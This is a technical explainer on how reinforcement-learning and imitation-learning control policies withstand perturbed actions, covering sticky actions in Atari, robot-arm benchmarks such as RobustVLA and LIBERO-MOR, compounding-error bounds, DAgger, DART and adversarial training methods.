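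However, these figures come from the last 100 episodes of training, and the agents trained with sticky actions switched on. DQN's results therefore show that it can learn to play well under the perturbation, but not how much a frozen policy trained without sticky actions would lose if they were switched on afterwards. An experiment by Hausknecht and Stone, which Machado and colleagues reproduce, is closer to a robustness test. It compared two versions of an agent on 61 games under several kinds of randomness, including repeated actions. The version that had memorized its moves did much worse under even mild randomness, while the one trained with some randomness held up better but scored lower when the game was deterministic.

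Sticky actions with ς = 0.25 are also a milder perturbation than replacing a quarter of an agent's actions at random. Agents usually choose an action only once every few frames, and at each frame the environment repeats the old action with probability 0.25 until the new one takes effect. If each choice lasts four frames, the old action persists through all four with probability 0.25⁴, or 0.4%, and on average it takes up about 8% of the frames. The substitute is also always something the agent recently chose to do. In the game Q\*bert, where an agent loses a life if it jumps off the pyramid, it can guard against a repeated jump by sending a "do nothing" command before it lands near an edge, which would not protect it from a random replacement.

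Later researchers adopted the rule as a standard. *Dopamine* (2018), a software framework for reinforcement learning, turns sticky actions on by default. In its tests, they usually lowered the scores of DQN and of Rainbow, an improved version of DQN, though Rainbow still scored higher. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (2019) used sticky actions with a probability of 0.25 in all its experiments.

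### RobustVLA and noise in robot arms

Recent tests have moved to vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and output movements for a robot. Developers usually build them from a pretrained vision-language model and train them to imitate recorded demonstrations. *RobustVLA* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested several of these models on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks such as putting a bowl on a plate. It applied 17 perturbations: five to actions, six to camera images, three to the environment and three to the instruction.

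Guo and colleagues concluded that actions were the most fragile channel. The model π0 completed 96.0% of its tasks without perturbation. Its success rate fell to 52.4% at an action noise of 0.05, which is 2.5% of the largest value they allow, and to zero at 0.1. They note that work on action-robust reinforcement learning often uses noise of 0.1 or more. They attribute the drop to accumulating errors, since a policy trained on fixed demonstrations has rarely seen the states that follow a mistake.

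They also proposed a training method that adds the most harmful small errors to the demonstrated actions and teaches the model to respond consistently to distorted inputs. The next table gives success rates under each action perturbation before and after this training.

| Action perturbation | Setting | π0 | With RobustVLA training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform noise | Between −0.04 and 0.04 | 63.5% | 69.8% |
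| Gaussian noise | Standard deviation 0.3 | 31.4% | 36.0% |
| Constant offset | 0.03 on every component | 23.0% | 42.3% |
| Random flips | 5% chance that a component jumps to an extreme | 52.7% | 58.7% |
| Sudden spikes | 5% chance that a component shifts by 1 | 51.7% | 59.7% |
| Average | | 44.5% | 53.3% |

The constant offset is smaller than the largest uniform error but does far more damage, probably because it never cancels out. If nothing corrected the errors, an offset of 0.03 would add up to 3 over 100 steps, while uniform noise would typically add up to about 0.23. Perturbations with the same ε can therefore have very different effects.

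The average gain of 8.8 percentage points recovers about a sixth of what π0 lost, while success without perturbations falls by only half a point. Most of the gain comes from training on perturbed actions. A version with only that training averaged 52.8%, while one trained only on distorted inputs averaged 48.5%, which is still better than π0.

Guo and colleagues found a much larger gain on a real robot arm, where they disturbed the motor calibration and communication link as well as the images, lighting and instructions. On one task with 25 demonstrations, π0 succeeded in 37.5% of perturbed trials and their model in 92.5%. These figures combine all the kinds of perturbation, so they don't show how much of the gain comes from robustness to action perturbations. Every model completed the task every time when undisturbed, so the unperturbed trials didn't reveal these differences. Training π0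 on 100 demonstrations raised its perturbed success rate to 65.0%, although its unperturbed rate was already 100%.

The headline result for π0 is harder to interpret. The paper doesn't specify which type of noise produced the 52.4%. Uniform noise is the best fit, since π0 scored 63.5% at 0.04. But uniform noise of up to 0.1 has a standard deviation of only 0.058, which seems too little to stop the robot completely when it still succeeds 31.4% of the time under Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.3. The results would be consistent if the 0.3 were a misprint for 0.03, but the paper doesn't confirm this. The drop to zero at 0.1 is therefore weak evidence about action noise in general.

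### LIBERO-MOR and the cost of delay

In *LIBERO-MOR*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) found a different ranking of perturbation types on tasks from the same LIBERO collection. They tested seven models on 40 tasks with 22 perturbations, each at three strengths, and matched every perturbed episode to an unperturbed one with the same task and starting state. On average, the models retained 60.8% of their unperturbed success rate under action perturbations and 55.4% under visual ones. They retained 54.0% when the perturbation affected the robot's sense of its own position, 56.4% when it affected the instruction, and 73.8% when it affected the environment.

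There were three action perturbations:

- Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.01, 0.05 or 0.1, under which policies retained roughly 64%;
- delays of one, three or five steps, under which they retained 47.7%;
- dropped commands, each replaced by a zero action with probability 0.05, 0.1 or 0.2, under which they retained 70.2%.

Delay did more damage than dropped commands for every model. With a five-step delay, the models retained between 15.7% and 44.5%. One likely reason is that delay makes every command late, whereas even the strongest dropout setting removes only one command in five. Also, if commands specify displacements, replacing a dropped command with zero leaves the arm where it is, and the next command can still be useful. A late command can move the arm in a direction that was right several steps ago. The results don't show that delay would be worse than dropout if both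 affected the same share of commands.

The unperturbed baseline is also a problem. π0.5, the successor to π0, succeeded 97% of the time when undisturbed, but only 60.5% to 76% of the time under the mildest setting of each of the 22 perturbations. Compressing the camera image at a JPEG quality of 90, which is barely visible, lowered success by 22.5 percentage points. Action noise of 0.01 lowered it by 24 points, and increasing that noise tenfold lowered it by only another 4.5. Adding one irrelevant object to the scene lowered success by 21.5 points, but adding five lowered it by only 4.

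With 200 episodes per setting, a success rate near 73% has a standard error of about 3 points, so chance can't explain a drop of this size. The simplest explanation may be that the perturbed episodes also differed from the unperturbed ones in some other way that lowered success under every perturbation. Chen, Li and colleagues don't suggest this, and attribute small reversals between strengths to limited samples, differences between tasks or lucky side effects. But if there is such a shared loss, the retained shares exaggerate the harm from mild perturbations, and changes between strengths are more informative. For π0.5, success fell from 72.5% to 35.0% between the shortest and longest delays, but only from 73.5% to 72.5% between the lowest and highest rates of dropped commands. The evidence of harm is therefore stronger for long delays than for noise or dropped commands.

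### Why the two benchmarks rank actions differently

The two studies tested different models, which could explain part of the disagreement. π0 failed completely at an action noise of 0.1, while π0.5 still succeeded 68.5% of the time with a standard deviation of 0.1. The studies may also differ in the shape of the noise and in how they convert normalized numbers into movements. But the choice of perturbations alone can reverse the ranking, even within a single study.

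Guo and colleagues report that π0 succeeds 44.5% of the time on average under five action perturbations and 62.6% under six visual ones. This difference depends on which visual perturbations are included. The visual average is raised by milder disturbances such as motion blur, under which π0 still succeeds 93.7% of the time. The most damaging of all 17 perturbations is also visual, and it reduces success to 20.8% by setting a tenth of the pixels to extreme values. With only these dead pixels and Gaussian image noise, the visual average would be 36.1%, lower than the average for actions.

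The result in *LIBERO-MOR* would reverse in the opposite direction if delay were the only action perturbation. Policies would then retain 47.7% in the action channel, less than in any of the other four channels. Individual models also differ from the average. Even with all the action perturbations included, two of the seven models, GR00T-N1.7 and CogACT, retain slightly less under action perturbations than under visual ones.

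Changing the perturbation strengths has a similar effect. At the mildest settings, π0.5 succeeds 73.0% of the time under action perturbations and 70.7% under visual ones. At the strongest, the figures are 58.7% and 40.9%. This larger gap comes mostly from a few severe visual tests, such as a heavy blur that reduces success to zero and a mask that hides 40% of the image. The ranking depends on a judgement about whether a delay of five steps is as severe as hiding 40% of the image.

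Guo and colleagues try to avoid this problem by expressing noise as a percentage of the largest possible value in each channel, but the same percentage isn't equally severe for images and actions. If noise shifts each pixel independently, averaging over a patch of 100 pixels reduces the noise tenfold. An action in these tasks has only seven components, each controlling a different part of the movement, so there is little to average over.

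The averages also depend on how perturbations are categorized. Guo and colleagues count an external push on the robot as an environmental perturbation. π0 succeeds in 37.1% of episodes with such pushes and in more than 93% under each of the other two environmental perturbations. Tessler and colleagues compare replacing an action to a sudden push, which would suggest that pushes belong in the action category. Moving them there would slightly lower the average success rate under action perturbations and make environmental perturbations look almost harmless.

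For a more useful comparison, an engineer could measure a particular robot's positioning errors, network delays and camera faults in normal use, then test the policy at those levels. Chen, Li and colleagues similarly point out that a robot with frequent communication delays calls for different priorities from one that often has poor visibility. The same policy might lose most of its performance to delay on an arm with a good camera and a slow network connection, but to poor images on a well-connected arm in a dusty workshop.

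## Why can one wrong action lead to many more?

The effect of a perturbation depends on what the policy does next. If a robot arm misses its target by a centimeter and the next command corrects the miss, the perturbation does little harm. Many learned policies fail to make that correction because of how developers train them, as Guo and colleagues suggested for π0.

The explanation comes from imitation learning, in which a policy learns to copy an expert (a person, a planning program or another controller) instead of maximizing a reward. In the simplest version, behavior cloning, developers record the expert's states and actions and train a network to predict the action from the state. An image classifier is trained the same way, but a policy's actions also determine which states it meets next. *DART* (Laskey, Lee and colleagues, 2017) describes an early self-driving car that drifted towards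 the edge of the road and could not get back. If a driver always stays in the middle of the lane, the recordings contain no examples of steering back from the edge. The cloned policy's action there may therefore be wrong, and a wrong action takes it even further from the states in its data. Researchers call this compounding error, and it can start with an outside disturbance, such as a gust of wind, or with the policy's own mistake.

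### The quadratic bound

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the extra cost can grow with the square of the episode's length. Suppose an episode has T steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1. Let eₜ be the probability that the policy's action at step t differs from the expert's *in the states the expert visits*, and let e be the average of eₜ over the episode. A short argument gives the bound:

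1. Until its first mistake, the policy has done exactly what the expert would have done, so it is still in states the expert visits. The probability that the first mistake comes at step t is therefore at most eₜ.
2. After that mistake, the error rate e no longer applies, because the policy may be in unfamiliar states. At worst it pays the full cost of 1 at step t and at every later step, or T − t + 1 in total.
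3. The expected extra cost is therefore at most Σₜ eₜ(T − t + 1), which is at most T × Σₜ eₜ = T × Te = T²e.

For T = 100 and e = 0.001, the bound is 10, even though the policy would make only 0.1 mistakes per episode if it stayed in the expert's states. When mistakes are equally likely at every step, the sum in the last line is only 5.05. It reaches 10 only if all the risk falls on the first step, so that one episode in ten goes wrong immediately and has a cost of 100. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites an example with this cost, so the bound is tight. The paper also cites a formula for a milder case. This formula matches a program that must repeat its previous output, 0 or 1, but flips it by mistake with probability e. After a flip, every output is wrong until the next flip. With e = 0.001, the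 program makes 4.7 errors on average in 100 steps.

### How forgiving the task is

Ross and colleagues give a second bound, for a policy that has error rate e in the states *it* visits. Let u be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. Suppose the learned policy controls the first t steps and the expert controls the rest. Moving the handover one step later adds at most u to the cost, and only when the two would choose differently at that step, so it adds at most ue on average. Moving the handover from the start of a T-step episode to the end takes T such changes, so the learned policy's average total cost is at most uTe higher than the expert's.

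With T = 100, e = 0.001 and u = 1, this bound is 0.1 instead of 10. The table uses the same e for other lengths.

| Steps T | T²e | uTe, u = 1 | uTe, u = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.1 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 1 | 10 |

If u is as large as T, as in the first row with u = 10, the second bound is no better than the first. The second bound is better elsewhere, but it uses a different error rate. A developer can estimate the first bound's error rate from recorded demonstrations, but has to run the policy to estimate the second's.

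The number u measures how much a single perturbed action can add to the total cost. The handover argument also applies when the expert chooses every action and a perturbation replaces each one with probability α. The extra cost is then at most uTα. For the ten steps beside the drop in the earlier example, u is 100, so the bound is 1,000α, close to the 955α calculated there.

However, u is based on the assumption that the expert takes over after a wrong action. A learned policy has to continue on its own, so the harm from a wrong action depends on how well the policy itself recovers. For example, u can be small in a driving task because an expert may return from the edge of the road in two seconds, while a clone that has never seen the edge drives off.

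### DAgger collects the missing states

DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), the method that Ross and colleagues proposed, obtains the expert's advice in the states the learner actually reaches:

1. Record the expert doing the task and train a first policy on the recordings.
2. Run the current policy and save the states it reaches.
3. Ask the expert which action it would take in each of those states.
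4. Add these states and answers to all the earlier data, and train a new policy on everything.
5. Repeat from step 2, then keep the policy that does best in validation.

In early rounds the expert can control some of the steps, so that a poor first policy doesn't fill the data with irrelevant states.

Ross and colleagues prove that after a number of rounds roughly proportional to uT, at least one of the policies has a cost no higher than the expert's cost plus uTe plus a constant. Here e is the average error of the best single policy on all the states collected. The proof assumes unlimited data in each round and a strongly convex loss. Such a loss has a single lowest point, and the losses used to train neural networks are generally not strongly convex in the network's weights. When uTe is 0.1, the constant could easily be the larger term.

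In experiments with the racing game Super Tux Kart, training a cloned policy on more laps by a human expert didn't improve it, because the laps were nearly identical. With DAgger, the kart stopped falling off the track after 15 rounds of one lap each. In Super Mario Bros., the cloned policy often got stuck against obstacles. The expert, a planning program, always jumped well before reaching them, so its recordings didn't show how to get past one at close range. DAgger's policies reached such positions during training, were given the expert's action for them, and learned to escape.

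The gain was smaller in handwriting recognition, where the program reads a word letter by letter and uses its previous guess as a clue to the next. Accuracy rose from 83.6% to 85.5%. Only a small part of the input depended on earlier guesses, since the program always saw the correct image of the next letter. (Language models, which read all their own earlier output, have a related problem called self-conditioning.)

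### DART perturbs the expert instead

DAgger has practical drawbacks. It lets a half-trained robot act, which can be dangerous, and people find it tedious to label actions after the fact. DART, the method of Laskey and colleagues, keeps the expert in control and perturbs the expert's actions, so that the demonstrations include corrections:

1. The expert demonstrates the task while software adds noise to each command. The training data pair each state with the *intended* command, so the policy doesn't learn to copy the noise.
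2. Train a policy on these demonstrations.
3. On demonstrations held out from training, compare the policy's commands with the expert's. The covariance matrix of the differences shows which components of the command have the largest errors and which go wrong together.
4. Scale this matrix to match a guess at the finished policy's total error, and use it to generate the noise for the next batch.
5. Collect that batch, retrain on all the data and repeat.

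Laskey and colleagues tested DART on four simulated walking robots, using a trained network as the expert. DART matched DAgger's final performance on all four. On Humanoid, which has 17 controls, DART's noise lowered the expert's reward by only 5% during data collection, while the policies that DAgger ran earned over 80% less reward than the expert. DART also needed about a third of DAgger's computing time.

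Four people then taught a real robot to reach a mustard bottle in a cluttered cupboard. Each person gave 10 demonstrations without noise and 30 more under each condition. Behavior cloning succeeded in 49% of trials. DART succeeded in 79% with noise scaled to three times the measured error and in 72% at six times. The difference between the two noise levels is small enough to be chance, but too much noise may have disturbed the people demonstrating.

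The theory behind DART is weaker than these results. It bounds the gap between training and execution error using the divergence between the robot's behavior and the expert's. For a deterministic expert and an imperfect robot, this divergence is infinite without noise and finite with Gaussian noise. The proof replaces an uninformative bound with a finite one, but doesn't show that the error falls.

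### Is the quadratic growth real?

Foster, Block and Misra (2024) show in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that longer tasks may be no harder to imitate if training minimizes the log-loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the policy gives to the expert's action.

The T²e bound still holds, but this is a reason to doubt that e stays fixed as T grows. Let p be the probability that the policy departs from the expert at any point in an episode. The extra cost is at most Tp. The quadratic bound follows from p ≤ Te, but p itself need not grow with T. Suppose a deterministic expert is one of a million candidate policies, and a learner picks any candidate that matches 1,000 complete demonstrations. By a standard calculation, p is at most ln(10⁸)/1,000, or 1.8%, with 99% confidence. This limit is the same for episodes of 100 or 10,000 steps, because a longer demonstration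 also gives the learner more chances to rule out wrong candidates. The extra cost over 100 steps is then at most 1.8, and this bound grows in proportion to T only because a longer episode has more steps that can add to the cost.

The calculation depends on exact matches, which are realistic for chess moves or words but not for motor torques, where a command of 0.4999 instead of 0.5 counts as a mistake. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) prove that even for a simple function of one variable, a learner given n exact samples can make its average error as small as 1/n and still have no guarantee of exactly matching a single new point. Then e = 1, and the quadratic bound of T² is worse than the obvious limit of T. For continuous actions, the analysis must include the size of the errors and whether the system amplifies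 them.

### When small errors grow exponentially

Control theorists call a system stable if the effects of a disturbance die out. The version that Simchowitz and colleagues use compares two runs of the same system with different starting states and actions:

‖sₜ₊₁ − s′ₜ₊₁‖ ≤ Cρᵗ‖s₁ − s′₁‖ + Σₖ₌₁ᵗ Cρᵗ⁻ᵏ‖aₖ − a′ₖ‖, with ρ < 1.

The effect of each difference shrinks by a factor ρ per step. For example, if sₜ₊₁ = 0.9sₜ + aₜ, a single push of 0.1 leaves a deviation of 0.035 after ten further steps if later actions don't respond to it. But suppose the expert always kept the system at s = 0, so the data don't show how to respond to a deviation, and the cloned policy happens to respond with a = 0.2s. This policy makes the otherwise stable system unstable, so the deviation grows by 10% per step and exceeds 1,000 after 100 steps.

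Simchowitz and colleagues prove that no learning algorithm can rule out this growth of errors if it uses only expert demonstrations and produces a simple policy. A simple policy has no memory, its average action varies smoothly with the state, and any randomness it adds is the same in every state. In some problems that are stable both with and without the expert in control, the policy's error over T steps is at least on the order of 1.05ᵀ times the achievable training error, up to a cap. At T = 100, that factor is 131. If the system may be unstable when left alone, the factor becomes 2ᵀ, even for policies that aren't simple. These are worst cases built for the proof, and they don't predict how fast errors grow on an ordinary robot.

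The proof uses pairs of systems that look identical in the demonstrations but need opposite corrections. A simplified version is sₜ₊₁ = ±1.1sₜ + aₜ, where the learner doesn't know the sign. Any policy of the form a = ks multiplies a deviation by k + 1.1 in one system and k − 1.1 in the other. At least one of these factors has a size of 1.1 or more, so the deviation grows in at least one of the systems. A policy that alternates between −1.1s and +1.1s removes the deviation within two steps, whichever sign is correct. Choosing between the two at random also works eventually, because each step has a one-in-two chance of removing the deviation. This explains why more complicated policies can help even when the expert's behavior is simple.

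In simulations of a stable system from the proof, the cloned policy's validation error fell during training, but its error when controlling the system rose. Sending random commands or none eventually did better than every learned policy. Diffusion policies, which generate actions by gradually refining random noise, did better than ordinary cloning.

Stability prevents this problem if the system remains stable when the learned policy reacts to changes in the state. Simchowitz and colleagues show that the extra cost is then at most C(2 + L)/(1 − ρ) times the total training error, where L limits how sharply the policy's action changes with the state. With C = 1, ρ = 0.9 and L = 1, the factor is 30 regardless of episode length. Ensuring this stability is difficult without knowing the dynamics.

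### Executing several actions before looking again

One way to keep errors from compounding is action chunking. The policy predicts a sequence of actions, and the robot executes several of them before the policy observes the state again. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) proves that sufficiently long chunks keep the error in use within a constant multiple of the training error, regardless of the number of steps T in the task. The proof assumes that the system is stable when left alone and that each chunk would be stable under some model of the system, even an inaccurate one.

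Chunking works because the policy can't react to a deviation during a chunk, so the system has time to damp it. As a rough illustration, suppose a badly learned reaction multiplies a deviation by five, and the deviation otherwise shrinks by 10% per step. Over a 16-step chunk, the deviation is multiplied by 5 × 0.9¹⁶ ≈ 0.93, so it shrinks from one chunk to the next. Predicting 16 actions but executing only the first would lose this benefit. In a simulated tool-hanging task, Zhang and colleagues found that executing slightly longer chunks greatly increased success, while the number of actions predicted mattered much less.

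Their stability result also covers outside perturbations, since the definition allows any change to the actions. The guaranteed decay factor per step becomes √ρ instead of ρ, so at ρ = 0.9 the effect of a perturbation shrinks by about 5% per step instead of 10%. A robot arm often meets the stability condition if its policy sends target positions to a fast low-level controller. A walking robot that falls over without constant correction doesn't meet it, and a long action chunk would only delay the robot's response to a push.

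For such systems, Zhang and colleagues prove that adding random noise of fixed strength to the expert's actions during one round of data collection can prevent errors from growing exponentially, if the dynamics and the expert's policy are smooth and the expert itself recovers from small disturbances. The earlier impossibility result doesn't apply, because the noise changes what the demonstrations contain. The noise enters through the actions, as the policy's own mistakes do, so it pushes the system in the directions where those mistakes can grow. Adversarial training instead picks the disturbances that do the most harm. Some demonstrations must stay free of noise, because noisy ones drift away from the expert's normal path and a policy trained only on them can inherit that drift.

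In tests on Humanoid, simple noise was more reliable than DAgger or DART. Laskey and colleagues had instead found that uniform noise gave unsafe policies. But they didn't tune their noise. It had a standard deviation of 1 on every control, which gives a typical total size of about 4 across Humanoid's 17 controls. The two results may differ more because of the amount of noise and the share of clean demonstrations than because DART shapes its noise to match the policy's errors.

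## How are control policies trained to withstand perturbed actions?

DAgger and DART depend on an expert who can show the right correction. A reinforcement learner has no expert, but it can discover corrections if some of its actions go wrong during training. The simplest way to make this happen is to execute a random action occasionally. Most reinforcement learners already do this, because an agent that always takes the action it currently rates best may never discover a better one. This exploration noise is an action perturbation, and what the agent learns from it depends on the algorithm.

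### SARSA and Q-learning beside a cliff

Shani, Efroni and Mannor (2018), in *Exploration Conscious Reinforcement Learning Revisited*, illustrate this with the cliff-walking example from Sutton and Barto's textbook. As in the two-route example, the shortest path to the goal runs along the edge. Q-learning and SARSA, another standard algorithm, both record the executed action a, the reward r and the next state s′. They then move their estimate of Q(s, a) towards a target:

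- Q-learning: r + γ max_b Q(s′, b)
- SARSA: r + γQ(s′, a′), where a′ is the action executed next

Q-learning computes its target as if the agent will take the best action next, while SARSA uses the action the agent actually takes, including random ones. SARSA's estimates therefore approach the average return of the noisy behavior. In the cliff-walking task, where a random step can send the agent off the cliff, SARSA keeps away from the edge as long as exploration continues. It collects more reward than Q-learning, which keeps walking along the edge and falling off.

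In the two-route example, Q-learning's estimate for continuing from the first cell beside the drop stays at −10. With α = 0.01, SARSA's estimate approaches −18.3 because the agent can still slip in any of the nine remaining cells. The SARSA agent therefore takes the safe route at the fork.

SARSA stays cautious only while its actions are noisy. Developers often reduce exploration towards zero during training, and in the limit SARSA then returns to the path along the cliff edge. An engineer who wants a policy that tolerates slips has to keep the training noise at the level expected in use.

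### Training for a fixed level of noise

Shani and colleagues turn this into an explicit objective. They look for the policy π with the highest return when the agent follows π with probability 1−α and a fixed random policy π₀ with probability α. This is the probabilistic model with a random stand-in for the adversary. They give two ways to learn such a policy:

- The "expected" method records executed actions and uses the target r + γ[(1−α) max_b Q(s′, b) + α Σ_b π₀(b | s′)Q(s′, b)]. If the average over π₀ became a minimum over b, this would be the target for the worst-case return.
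- The "surrogate" method records the intended action and treats the noise as part of the environment.

With a table of exact values, both lead to the same policy. Shani and colleagues also prove that if the best policy for a given α is run with less noise, its return never falls, though it may no longer be the best policy. In the two-route example, a policy trained at α = 0.01 still incurs a penalty of 14 after the noise stops, although 10 is then possible. With Gaussian noise on numerical actions, removing the noise can lower the return.

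Training with noise has a cost and a benefit, and their theory bounds both. Let L be the largest expected loss, in any state, from taking one action from π₀ and then acting optimally without noise. Let δ be the largest error in the learner's value estimates. The noisy policy's return then falls short of the noise-free optimum by at most

αL/(1−γ) + 2(1−α)γδ/(1−γ).

The first term is the loss from acting randomly, and the second is the loss from estimation errors, which matter less when the agent follows its own estimates less often. With γ = 0.99, raising α from 0.01 to 0.3 increases the first term from L to 30L and reduces the second from 196δ to 139δ. This lowers the bound only if δ is more than about half of L, so the bound is a poor argument for heavy noise near a cliff.

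The same problem arises in a maze with a narrow passage beside a cliff. The agent must explore a lot to get through the passage, but at α = 0.3 the best policy under noise is to stay on the near side and never try to reach the goal. Shani and colleagues reduced α to 0.1 in and next to the passage, which made the learned policy less conservative. This requires knowing in advance where the dangerous states are.

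They then tested DDPG, a standard method for numerical actions, on simulated robots. DDPG trains an actor network to choose actions and a critic network to estimate their Q-values. Like Q-learning, ordinary DDPG assumes that later actions will be free of noise. The surrogate version changes only which action the program stores. Both versions trained with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.2. The table gives returns during training, with noise, and during testing, without it.

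| Simulated task | DDPG, noise on | DDPG, noise off | Surrogate version, noise on | Surrogate version, noise off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 809 | 1,611 | 993 | 1,754 |
| HalfCheetah | 2,255 | 2,729 | 3,848 | 4,579 |
| Hopper | 1,864 | 3,099 | 2,566 | 3,037 |
| Humanoid | 1,281 | 1,688 | 1,703 | 2,154 |
| InvertedPendulum | 694 | 999 | 998 | 1,000 |
| Walker2d | 1,722 | 3,031 | 2,587 | 3,501 |

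InvertedPendulum, where the agent balances a pole, gives the clearest comparison, because both policies are nearly perfect without noise and only the surrogate version stays that way with it. On Hopper, the share of performance retained under noise rises from 60% to 84%, with almost no loss in unperturbed performance. On HalfCheetah, the surrogate version performs much better both with and without noise, but the retained share barely changes (83% and 84%), so it learned to run better without becoming noticeably more robust.

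Results on five Atari games were also mostly positive. Shani and colleagues chose games in which one wrong move can end the episode, and replaced 1% of actions in training and 0.1% in tests. The surrogate method raised the test score from 9,049 to 12,846 on Riverraid but lowered it from 402 to 392 on Breakout. The expected method scored lower than the surrogate method on all five games. The gap was only 2 points on Breakout, but on Frostbite the expected method scored 1,638 and the surrogate method 2,686. Since the two methods have the same objective, the difference must come from how well the networks learn it.

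None of these tests used more noise than the agents were trained with. *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization* gives some evidence on whether noise training also helps against deliberate attacks. One of its baselines is TD3, the successor to DDPG, trained with uniform random noise added to every action. Under the strongest attack, noise training raised the return from 719 to 2,130 on Ant and from 740 to 1,064 on Walker2d, but made no difference on HalfCheetah. Its effect on unperturbed performance ranged from an 8% loss on Hopper to a 15% gain on HalfCheetah. Strangely, the noise-trained policy for Ant did worse than ordinary TD3 under random noise, with a return of 4,766 against 5,447.

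The gains may be modest partly because ordinary TD3 already includes some noise training. It adds a small random disturbance to the next action when computing a target, so its critic is never trained as if actions were executed perfectly.

### Training against an adversary

Random noise seldom produces the most damaging combination of errors, so an agent that trains with it gets little practice against them. Tessler and colleagues instead train a second network to find harmful actions. Their method, action-robust DDPG, has an actor, an adversary and one critic that serves both. In the probabilistic version, training repeats these steps:

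1. Execute the actor's action with probability 1−α and the adversary's with probability α, plus any exploration noise. Store the executed action, the reward and the next state.
2. Move the critic's estimate towards r + γ[(1−α)Q(s′, actor's action) + αQ(s′, adversary's action)].
3. Adjust the actor's weights so that its actions have higher Q-values.
4. After several actor updates, adjust the adversary's weights once, so that its actions have lower Q-values.

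One critic is enough because the adversary in this zero-sum game can use the agent's Q-values with the sign reversed. As in the exact probabilistic model, the actor learns caution only through the values of later states. In the noisy version, each network's gradient passes through the blend of the two actions.

Tessler and colleagues tuned the method on Hopper. They tried α values of 0.01, 0.05, 0.1, 0.15 and 0.2, between 2 and 20 actor updates per adversary update, and three kinds of exploration. They trained each combination five times and then ran 100 episodes without an adversary, using robot masses that hadn't occurred in training. The probabilistic version did best with α between 0.1 and 0.15 and did worse outside that range. Small changes in the settings could radically change the noisy version's performance. They chose α = 0.1 for both versions, with ten actor updates per adversary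 update for the probabilistic version and one for the noisy version.

The best α in this search helped policies handle unfamiliar masses, but it is weak evidence of how often a real robot's commands will fail. An engineer who knows the fault rate might need a different value.

With these settings fixed, they tested other simulated robots, varying the robot's mass and the probability that a random action replaced the chosen one. Both versions beat ordinary DDPG in most domains, usually even with the original mass and no replaced actions. The robustness learned against a trained adversary thus carried over to random replacement and to some changes in mass. But the tests didn't include a newly trained adversary, so they don't show how well the policies perform in the worst case.

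The clearest failure was on InvertedPendulum, where the probabilistic version did worse than ordinary DDPG. Tessler and colleagues suggest that settings tuned on Hopper may not suit this task, or that the adversary was too strong for the agent to learn to balance the pole at all. The second explanation fits the results of Shani and colleagues, whose agent learned the same task almost perfectly under Gaussian noise. If an adversary knocks the pole over early in most episodes, the agent rarely experiences successful balancing.

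Training against an adversary also improved performance when nothing perturbed the actions, and exploration seems to be part of the reason. On Hopper, the probabilistic version beat the baseline even without exploration noise, so the adversary's interventions were apparently enough to lead the agent to new states. In another experiment, Tessler and colleagues kept the robust updates but let the actor alone collect the data. The noisy version kept most of its gain, which suggests that the gain came mainly from the updates. The probabilistic version lost its advantage, so it needed both the updates and the adversary's actions in the data.

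A further experiment reversed the balance, giving the adversary more updates than the actor. In theory the order shouldn't matter for the probabilistic version, but performance fell. This may be entirely because the actor received fewer updates, or a stronger adversary may have pushed it into a poor strategy early on.

The method needs only modest extra computation, for one more network and one adversary update per ten actor updates. Data collection is the larger practical problem, because a tenth of the executed actions are deliberately harmful. These actions do no damage in a simulator but could wreck a real machine.

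### Computing the worst disturbance from a second critic

Later work has tried to remove the adversary network used in these 2019 experiments. *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization* introduces optimal-adversary-aware policy iteration, which searches for the worst disturbance directly. The method adds an extra critic, Q_adv, to an existing algorithm. In the TD3 version, the ordinary critics train as usual, while Q_adv learns the worst-case Q-value defined earlier for the additive model. Its target therefore contains the minimum of Q_adv(s′, a′ + δ) over all permitted disturbances δ, where a′ is the actor's next action. The disturbances occur only inside this calculation, so the robot never has to execute an adversary's action in training.

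Finding the minimum means searching a box with one dimension per motor. The method uses projected gradient descent, which repeats the update

δ ← clip(δ − (ε/K) sign(∇Q_adv(s′, a′ + δ)), −ε, ε)

The search takes K steps, with K between 15 and 20. Each step changes every motor's disturbance by ε/K in the direction that lowers the Q-value according to the gradient, and clipping keeps the total within the limit. The published formula has a plus sign, which would search for the best disturbance instead of the worst and is presumably a misprint. If the search starts from zero, a motor's disturbance reaches the full ε only if all K steps go the same way. The search can also miss the worst disturbance if the critic has several local minima.

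The actor then trains on a weighted sum of the two estimates,

ωQ(s, a) + (1−ω)Q_adv(s, a + δ\*),

where a is the actor's action and δ\* is the worst disturbance found. The weight ω lies between 0.4 and 0.6, depending on the task. This is a departure from the theory, which proves convergence for an agent that maximizes the worst-case return alone. With ω near one half, the method looks for a compromise, and the theorem doesn't apply to it.

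The two parts of the sum can pull the actor's weights in opposite directions. Suppose the ordinary critic's gradient is (1, 0) and the second critic's is (−1, 1). Their average is (0, 0.5), which doesn't improve unperturbed performance. When two gradients conflict like this, the method removes from each the part that opposes the other. The first becomes (0.5, 0.5), the second becomes (0, 1), and their average is (0.25, 0.75), which improves both critics' estimates. Removing this step lowered the return on Ant from 6,228 to 5,587 without perturbations and from 2,853 to 2,127 under the strongest attack.

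The next table compares the full method with its predecessors. Each cell lists the return without perturbations, then the return under the strongest attack. For the adversarial training of Tessler and colleagues, the table shows whichever of their two versions scored higher.

| Simulated robot | TD3 | TD3 with random noise | Adversarial training | TD3 with second critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 5,548 / 719 | 5,330 / 2,130 | 705 / 56 | 6,228 / 2,853 |
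| Walker2d | 3,953 / 740 | 3,830 / 1,064 | 2,616 / 1,070 | 4,725 / 1,172 |
| Hopper | 3,155 / 621 | 2,887 / 778 | 2,865 / 806 | 3,618 / 914 |
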